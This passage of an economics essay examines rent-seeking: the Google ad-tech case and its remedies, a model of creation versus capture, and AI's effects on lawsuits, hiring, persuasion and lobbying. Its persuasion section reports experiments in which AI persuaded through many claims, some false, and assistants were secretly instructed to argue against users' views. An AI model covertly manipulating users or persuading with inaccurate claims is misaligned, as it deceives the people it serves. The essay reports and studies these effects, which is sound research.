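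Her evidence included AdX's fee, which was 20% of each transaction for more than a decade, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Judge Rejects Google AdX Sale, Orders Access for Rivals*. The article also reports a calculation that Google served 91% of publishers' ad server impressions worldwide in 2022. According to excerpts from the ruling in Tech Policy Press, Google kept the fee at 20% while other exchanges cut theirs, and customers generally stayed. In a competitive market they would have moved, but publishers couldn't easily do so because bids from Google's own advertisers reached them mainly through AdX, and AdX worked fully only with DFP.

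If competition had pushed the fee down to 10%, a publisher would keep 90 cents of each dollar bid instead of 80, which is 12.5% more. The extra 10 cents is a transfer from publishers to Google, but the two sides also spent effort fighting over it. Google's First Look policy let AdX buy a publisher's space before other exchanges could bid. Publishers and rival exchanges responded with header bidding, software that collects bids from many exchanges before contacting Google's ad server. But the best of those bids was then sent to Google's ad server, where AdX could see it before bidding and win by paying a cent more. This advantage was known as Last Look. Google later gave it up but introduced Unified Pricing Rules, which stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other buyers. Header bidding created some value by making auctions more competitive, but much of the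 effort spent on it would have been unnecessary without the tie.

Google argues that the auctions work better when one company runs all the tools. EconoTimes reports that, before the trial on remedies, a Google vice president said separating the tools would reduce publishers' revenue and raise advertisers' costs. Some saving from integration is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Google's fee held steady for ten years while rivals became cheaper.

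The transfer is moderate. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported $265 billion of advertising revenue in 2024, of which $30 billion came from ads on other companies' sites and apps. If 10% of that $30 billion were excess fees, the rent would be about $3 billion a year. This is probably an overestimate, because the $30 billion includes apps and other products that the case did not cover. Rents may be larger in search, where another US judge found in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly and could raise the price of text ads without worrying about competitors.

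### Remedies in the United States and Europe

The Justice Department and 17 states wanted Google to sell AdX, publish the code that decides the final auction in DFP, and possibly sell the rest of DFP later. On 2 September 2026 Judge Brinkema refused all three and ordered Google to change its conduct instead. AdX must send live bids to competing ad servers, and both AdX and DFP must work with Prebid, the free software behind most header bidding. The US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026) says the order also requires Google to share data and bans bidding that favours its own products.

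Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, explains that the judge considered a sale too complex and thought open access would achieve the same end. The judge also noted that no buyer had committed to AdX, and that AI might disrupt open-web advertising anyway. The plaintiffs had argued that whenever Google dropped one unfair policy, it found another. Montoya thinks the ruling changes little, because the order lasts six years instead of the 15 the plaintiffs wanted and leaves out DV360, the buying tool for large advertisers. Vasant (2026), in *Google adtech monopoly decision prioritizes speed to bolster competition*, argues that a sale would have taken years and involved a long appeal, so new conduct rules may bring competition sooner.

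A company that owns both the exchange and the ad server still gains by favouring itself, so a monitor has to catch it each time. A separate owner of AdX would have no ad server to favour. The rules aim to lower the 20% fee by making AdX easier to leave, so a fair test of them will be whether the fee falls.

The rules are not yet in force. *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 41-page draft judgment that the two sides filed on 2 October, with their rival wordings side by side. They disagree about the deadline for opening AdX, the monitor's powers, access to data, and whether publishers outside the United States must wait longer. In the opinion, the judge expects Google to carry out the changes within 15 months. The draft covers advertising space on ordinary web pages but not search, social networks, mobile apps or streaming, where advertisers spend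 most of their money. The Justice Department could still appeal for a sale, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

The European Commission reached a similar finding on 5 September 2025, after a four-year investigation. It fined Google, ordered it to stop favouring its own services, and gave it 60 days to propose a way to end its conflicts of interest (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €2.95 billion over abusive practices in online advertising technology*, 2025). *Google fined EUR2.95 billion as EU adtech probe overcomes hiccup* (Crofts and Hirst, 2025) reports that concerns about trade with the United States had blocked the decision a few days earlier, and that Google planned to appeal.

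According to the trade news site PPC Land, competition commissioner Teresa Ribera said at the time that selling part of the business appeared to be the only effective solution. In November 2025 Google proposed changing its products without selling any of the business. According to Euractiv's *Un an après, l’UE bute à nouveau sur le démantèlement* (2026), the question of a sale was still open a year after the fine, and the American ruling had become another obstacle. The Commission may still order a sale on its own, but it would now have to explain why conduct rules that an American court accepted are not enough.

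### Engineers who work on advertising

In 2011 Jeff Hammerbacher, who had led Facebook's data team, complained that "the best minds of my generation" were thinking about how to make people click on ads. If he was right, online advertising could slow growth by taking people away from discovery, as in the theory of Murphy and colleagues.

Nobody has counted the people who work on online advertising. Alphabet and Meta had about 257,000 employees in total at the end of 2024, but neither publishes how many work on advertising. Specialist companies are small, and two of the largest, The Trade Desk and Criteo, have about 3,500 staff each. Government statistics classify software developers by industry, not by what their software does. The closest career data are for AI researchers. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that about 70% of new US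 doctorates in AI went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Many joined companies that get most of their revenue from advertising, but the data don't show whether they worked on advertisements, translation or robots.

A rough upper estimate assumes that a fifth of Alphabet's and Meta's staff build advertising systems and that smaller companies employ another 10,000 people to do so, for a total of about 60,000. UNESCO counted almost 9 million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018. If all 60,000 became researchers, research effort would rise by about 0.7%, and in Jones's equation with a constant population, d = 3 and λ = 1, knowledge would eventually be 0.2% higher. If each were worth three average researchers, knowledge would eventually be about 0.7% higher. The true gain would be smaller, because without these jobs some of the engineers would have gone to banks or games companies,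 and because some of their work helps buyers find products.

Advertising income also pays for research. Alphabet and Meta spent about $93 billion on research and development in 2024, and advertising brings in about three quarters of Alphabet's revenue and nearly all of Meta's. Most of this money goes to developing their own products, including advertising systems. If a quarter of the $93 billion paid for work that others can build on, at $400,000 a person, it would employ about 58,000 people, about as many as the guess for adtech. These figures rest on assumptions, but they make it hard to argue that the industry is a large net drain on research.

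The research has been important. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Google's subsidiary DeepMind built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and two of its creators received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Meta gave away PyTorch, the software that many laboratories use to train AI models.

Without advertising, however, companies would still have had the money and could have spent it on their own research. Most advertisers sell things like insurance or shampoo, though, and would probably have spent little of it that way. OpenAI and Anthropic later built leading models mainly with money from investors and customers, so AI research does not need advertising profits now. But in 2017 few investors would have paid for a new way of translating sentences without knowing what product it might lead to.

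## Automation used for rent-seeking

Many technologies can be used both to create wealth and to take it from others. The software that helps a small guitar shop find buyers also helps large shops take customers from one another. A language model can draft a useful contract or a baseless lawsuit. Glode and Ordoñez point out in a 2022 draft that AI speeds up both the invention of new drugs and the copying of rivals' inventions. The machines that could make up for missing workers in a constant population therefore also make rent-seeking easier, an effect the growth models leave out.

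### Firms that both create and capture

Murphy and colleagues assumed that technology improves only production, and that people choose between production and rent-seeking. In the model that Glode and Ordoñez published in 2025, every firm does both, and technology can improve both. Two rival firms each have a fixed amount of resources, such as staff, and divide it between creating output and taking part of the other's output:

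profit = own output × (1 − share the rival takes) + rival's output × share the firm takes

If a new tool makes every firm twice as good at creating, an hour spent creating yields twice as much. An hour spent taking a share of a rival's output also yields twice as much, because that output has doubled. The relative return to the two activities is unchanged, so firms split their time between them as before.

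A tool that makes every firm better at capturing what others make shifts resources from creation to capture, even if it improves creation far more. Each firm gains more from capture, and it gains less from creation because it expects to lose more of what it makes.

A simple example shows how much this matters. Each firm has one unit of resources and spends a part x of it on capture. Its output is p × √(1 − x), and it takes a share q × √x of its rival's output, where p and q measure how good firms are at creating and capturing. The square roots mean that four times the resources produce only twice the result. Each firm moves resources until a little more creation and a little more capture earn the same:

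p × (1 − q√x) / (2√(1 − x)) = p × √(1 − x) × q / (2√x)

The p on each side cancels, and the rest simplifies to √x = q. So

share of resources spent on capture = q²

output = p × √(1 − q²)

If q is 0.3, each firm spends 9% of its resources on capture, takes 9% of its rival's output and loses 9% of its own. These transfers cancel out, and both firms produce 4.6% less than they would if neither spent anything on capture. If AI then doubles p and raises q to 0.5, firms spend 25% of their resources on capture, and output rises 82% instead of the 100% it would have risen had q stayed at 0.3.

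The table shows what happens if p and q keep rising in proportion.

| p | q | Resources spent on capture | Output | Output without capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1% | 0.99 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 9% | 2.86 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 25% | 4.33 | 5 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 49% | 5.00 | 7 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 81% | 3.92 | 9 |

Output peaks when q is about 0.71, and beyond that point better technology makes both firms poorer. Glode and Ordoñez find a similar peak in their numerical illustration, which uses different formulas, but their peak comes only when q is close to 1, and output then falls by only about 1%.

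The last rows of the table are unlikely to describe a real economy. Nobody can take more than a rival has, so q eventually stops rising, while p has no such limit. If q settled at 0.5, output would stay 13% below its potential but would grow as fast as p. To cancel out a doubling of p, q would have to rise from 0.3 to 0.88, with firms spending 77% of their resources on capture.

Progress confined to one firm has a different effect. If only one firm's p doubles and its rival doesn't react, that firm cuts its spending on capture from 9% of its resources to 2.4%, because its own output has become more valuable than what it could take. If only its q rises to 0.5, it raises that share to 22%. An early adopter of AI may therefore spend less on capture, even though its industry would not do so once every firm had the same tool. Case studies of early adopters could easily be too optimistic about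 how AI affects capture across an industry.

### When better technology doesn't increase capture

The result depends on capturers taking a share of what others make, so that their income grows with other people's output. If they compete for fixed sums, progress in creation draws resources away from capture. Suppose each firm wins q × √x from its rival whatever the rival produces. With p at 1 and q at 0.3, it spends 8.3% of its resources on capture. If p doubles and q rises to 0.5, it spends 5.9%. Glode and Ordoñez give such a counterexample in a footnote.

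Real rent-seeking includes both types. Lobbying for a share of tax revenue fits the main model, since revenue grows with the economy. Lawsuits can be of either type. A plaintiff whose claim exceeds a company's assets gains more if the company becomes richer, but a patent troll that demands slightly less than the cost of a defence gains nothing when its target becomes more productive.

The example also assumes that q depends only on technology. Laws, courts and passwords lower q, and new technology can improve these too, but protection also uses resources. In Glode and Ordoñez's model, applied to high-speed trading, better technology for jumping ahead of other people's orders also leads banks to spend more on defending themselves.

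The theory is consistent with slow growth despite fast computers, but nobody has measured q for a whole economy. According to the 2022 draft, US output grew about 3.5% a year in the 1990s and 1.6% in the 2010s, even though technical progress was rapid. These figures are for total output, so part of the decline reflects slower population growth.

### When machines do the capturing

If machines did the rent-seeking, the people who now do it could do other work. In a country with a constant population this would be a gain, because many lawyers and traders could have worked in research.

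The total cost of capture might not fall, though. In Tullock's raffle, rivals for a fixed prize spend the same amount whatever a ticket costs. If AI cuts the cost of a legal brief to a tenth, two rivals for a $100 prize still spend $25 each, but they file ten times as many briefs. If cheaper briefs also attract more rivals, total spending rises, from $50 with two rivals to $90 with ten. More of that money would go to chips and electricity, and less to lawyers' time.

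Factories and laboratories also need the chips and electricity that firms use for capture, and Glode and Ordoñez show that capture can make resources more expensive for everyone. In their illustration, each firm has 25 units of resources and quickly runs out of good ways to use them for creation. If q is 0.5, their formulas imply that firms spend 12 of the 25 units on capture. Output is only 3% lower than without capture, but a unit of resources costs 86% more. In the square-root example, where creation has more room to grow, the price is 13% lower than without capture. The price of chips is therefore not a reliable sign of whether firms are rent-seeking.

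Capture does more lasting damage in an economy where machines do every task. Such an economy grows by building more machines, and machines busy with capture don't help to build others. If a share c of the machines does nothing but capture, and the rest work as well as before, then

growth = saving rate × B × (1 − c) − depreciation rate

where B is yearly output per unit of capital. With Jones and Tonetti's saving rate of 20%, a B of 0.4 and depreciation of 5%, growth is 3% a year without capture. It falls to 2.3% if 9% of machines do capture and to 1% if 25% do, and it stops at 37.5%. Where people do the research, as in Jones's equation with d = 3, diverting some of them into capture hardly changes growth in the long run.

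People may also compete for the machines themselves. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which AI will one day replace all human labour and richer households will control more of the AI. Households therefore save more now to get ahead of one another, but because they all do so, nobody gains a larger share and everyone consumes less in the meantime. Interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. Unlike most rent-seeking, this saving pays for useful capital. The model also assumes that the total amount of AI labour is fixed, so one household's gain has to be another's loss. If companies can build more AI systems whenever it is profitable, households have much less reason to compete.

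### Lawsuits without lawyers

US federal courts provide some of the best data on what happens when AI makes a contest easier to enter. Anyone can bring a civil case there without a lawyer, but writing a valid complaint used to be very hard for most people. For about two decades, people represented themselves in around 11% of cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, report that the share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found almost the same increase among plaintiffs in 2.8 million filings. The share began to climb steadily after ChatGPT was released in November 2022, as one would expect if people were gradually learning to use it.

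The increase is largest in fields such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is explaining the facts clearly. It is almost absent in patent and securities cases. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, but 18% of those from early 2026. This doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, because everybody got access to the same tools at about the same time, so there is no comparison group.

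Each case also now generates more entries in the court's records. By the second quarter of 2025, a case with a self-represented party generated 23.3 entries in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. When both sides had lawyers, the number rose from 18.2 to 22.5, probably because lawyers use AI too. Outcomes hardly changed. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 63%, up from 60% before AI, and the self-represented side won outright in fewer than 1% in both periods. This resembles Tullock's raffle, in which both sides buy more tickets and their odds stay the same.

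But many of the new plaintiffs may not be seeking rents. Someone who can't afford a lawyer but sues on a good claim helps enforce the law, which makes other people's contracts and rights more reliable. Shah and Levy found that settlements rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter, but the data don't distinguish fair compensation from payments to end nuisance suits. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI drafting cited more legal authorities than others filed in the same period, yet judges dismissed 61% of them and 54% of the others. The apparently AI-drafted complaints came more often from first-time filers, so a few habitual litigants can't explain the surge.

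When plaintiffs use AI to sue without a lawyer, defendants pay part of the cost. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) quotes a lawyer for employers who says these cases cost 10% to 15% more than usual to defend. Another defence lawyer described getting replies to her filings within an hour. Both lawyers represent defendants, but the economics support their accounts. Refusing to settle will make a patent troll drop a case if it expects to lose money at trial, but it is a weaker defence against a plaintiff who pays no lawyer and drafts each motion in minutes. In one case, a law firm asked for more than $210,000 for time spent checking fake citations and answering bad-faith filings, and the judge awarded it about $66,000.

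The total cost is still small. By Cohen-Sasson's averages, self-represented plaintiffs filed about 9,000 more federal cases a year after ChatGPT than before. If each cost the defendant $50,000, the total would be roughly $450 million a year, or 0.0015% of US output. State and local courts handle over 90% of civil cases, so the national total could be many times larger and still be a tiny share of output. Delay may be a bigger problem than the money. Both litigants can automate, but only Congress can add federal judges, and Shah and Levy note that interim rules forbid judges to draft opinions with AI, so judges limit how quickly courts can decide cases.

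### Job applications

A job application is partly a contest, since one applicant's success is usually another's failure. It also creates value if it helps the employer find the right person. AI can make applications less useful for this by making them all look good.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where people apply for short-term work with a written proposal and a price. Before language models, a carefully tailored proposal showed effort, and applicants who made more effort were more likely to finish the job. Employers were willing to pay more for tailored proposals. Being one standard deviation more tailored than average helped an applicant as much as asking $26 less, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. After language models spread, tailored proposals no longer predicted who would do the job well, and employers stopped paying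 much extra for them.

The researchers then simulated the same market with no useful proposals. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The total gain to workers and employers fell by only 1%, partly because applicants no longer spent time writing. Workers lost about 4%, and employers, who paid lower wages, gained slightly. This is a simulation of one kind of job, but it suggests that applications that take little effort to write change who gets hired much more than how much the economy produces.

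*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies an AI tool for writing proposals that the same website gave to some of its paying members in April 2023. Members with access seemed to hear back from employers about 5% more often, although this estimate is fragile. Across the whole market, the link between a tailored proposal and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. Employers gave more weight to applicants' work history on the site, which is harder to fake but favours established workers over newcomers. Cui, Dias and Ye found no change in total hiring, completed jobs or wages during the five months after the launch. This is consistent with the tool moving jobs between applicants without creating any, though five months is a short time.

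Employers could respond with tests that AI cannot pass for the applicant. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models a contest where people can raise their scores through routine work or original thinking. As AI gets better at routine work, contestants rely on it more, until scores no longer show who is able. The remedy in the model is to test original thinking and give the best performers a larger share of the reward. The evidence comes from online data-science contests held before ChatGPT, in which better contestants used more creative methods but no more routine ones. This supports the model's account of contests with weak AI, but is little evidence of what happens when AI is strong. The advice to test for creativity also assumes that AI will stay bad at it, which is doubtful now that AI can solve famous open problems in mathematics.

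### Persuasion

Sellers, charities and political campaigns all spend money on persuasion, and much of the effect cancels out when rivals do the same. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, in which AI systems and human persuaders held text conversations with people about political issues or a donation. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

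In the donation experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers, paid £140 an hour, raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over an ordinary conversation, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The gift is a transfer, and whether it creates value depends on how the charity uses it. The experiment involved only one charity, so it didn't test whether charities that all used AI would raise more money in total or mostly take donors from one another.

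AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at noticing false ones. This matters for rent-seeking because a persuader who doesn't care about accuracy can produce claims with less effort than one who does. After a median of ten months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months neither AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new donation.

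These participants had agreed to sit through a conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead gave 3,160 people a general-purpose assistant to use for their own purposes, and secretly instructed some of the assistants to argue against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks, this moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

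Four in ten users in the secret group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added features that steered conversations towards the economy. Low exposure is only part of the explanation, because users whose conversations offered more openings for the argument were no more persuaded. Users also rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this would risk losing customers.

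The two studies are compatible. AI has made arguments very easy to produce, but people still have limited attention, and many don't want to give it to politics. This limits persuasion, as judges' time limits the courts. A stronger instruction might have worked better in the secret experiment, and participants had used the assistant for only four weeks before it began. Velez and colleagues suggest a fairly easy defence, in which outsiders regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers begin to favour one side.

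Zhang and Zhang (2025), in the theoretical paper *AI-Enabled Rent-Seeking*, assume that AI makes markets more transparent but also helps people manipulate information. They require transparency to settle at a constant level in the long run, which is possible only if manipulation cancels out all of AI's improvement. The long-run amount of manipulation therefore equals the gain in transparency from AI divided by the harm each unit of manipulation does, so the more AI improves transparency, the more manipulation there is. The paper supports this result with simulations but no observed data.

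### Lobbying

Evidence on AI in lobbying is much thinner. The best-known case concerns rules to reduce pollution from gas appliances in southern California. According to a Los Angeles Times story carried by Government Technology, the regional air regulator received more than 20,000 comments against the rules through CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered" campaign platform. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) reports that the regulator's board rejected the rules by seven votes to five, and that the gas company SoCalGas opposed them. CiviClick's founder told Canary Media that the company had not used AI in this campaign, though it offers clients AI tools that personalise messages.

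So the case may not involve AI, and nobody can show that the comments changed the vote. But it does show how an interest group could imitate public support without persuading anybody once letters take almost no effort to write. Officials treat large numbers of letters as a sign of public feeling because writing one used to take some effort, much as employers trusted a tailored application.

AI-drafted letters could also help people who are usually too scattered to lobby. A consumer who would lose $20 a year from a tariff won't spend an evening writing to a legislator, but might approve a letter that AI drafts in a few seconds. If officials can check that the senders are real, this would reduce the free-riding that now favours small, organised groups such as sugar producers.
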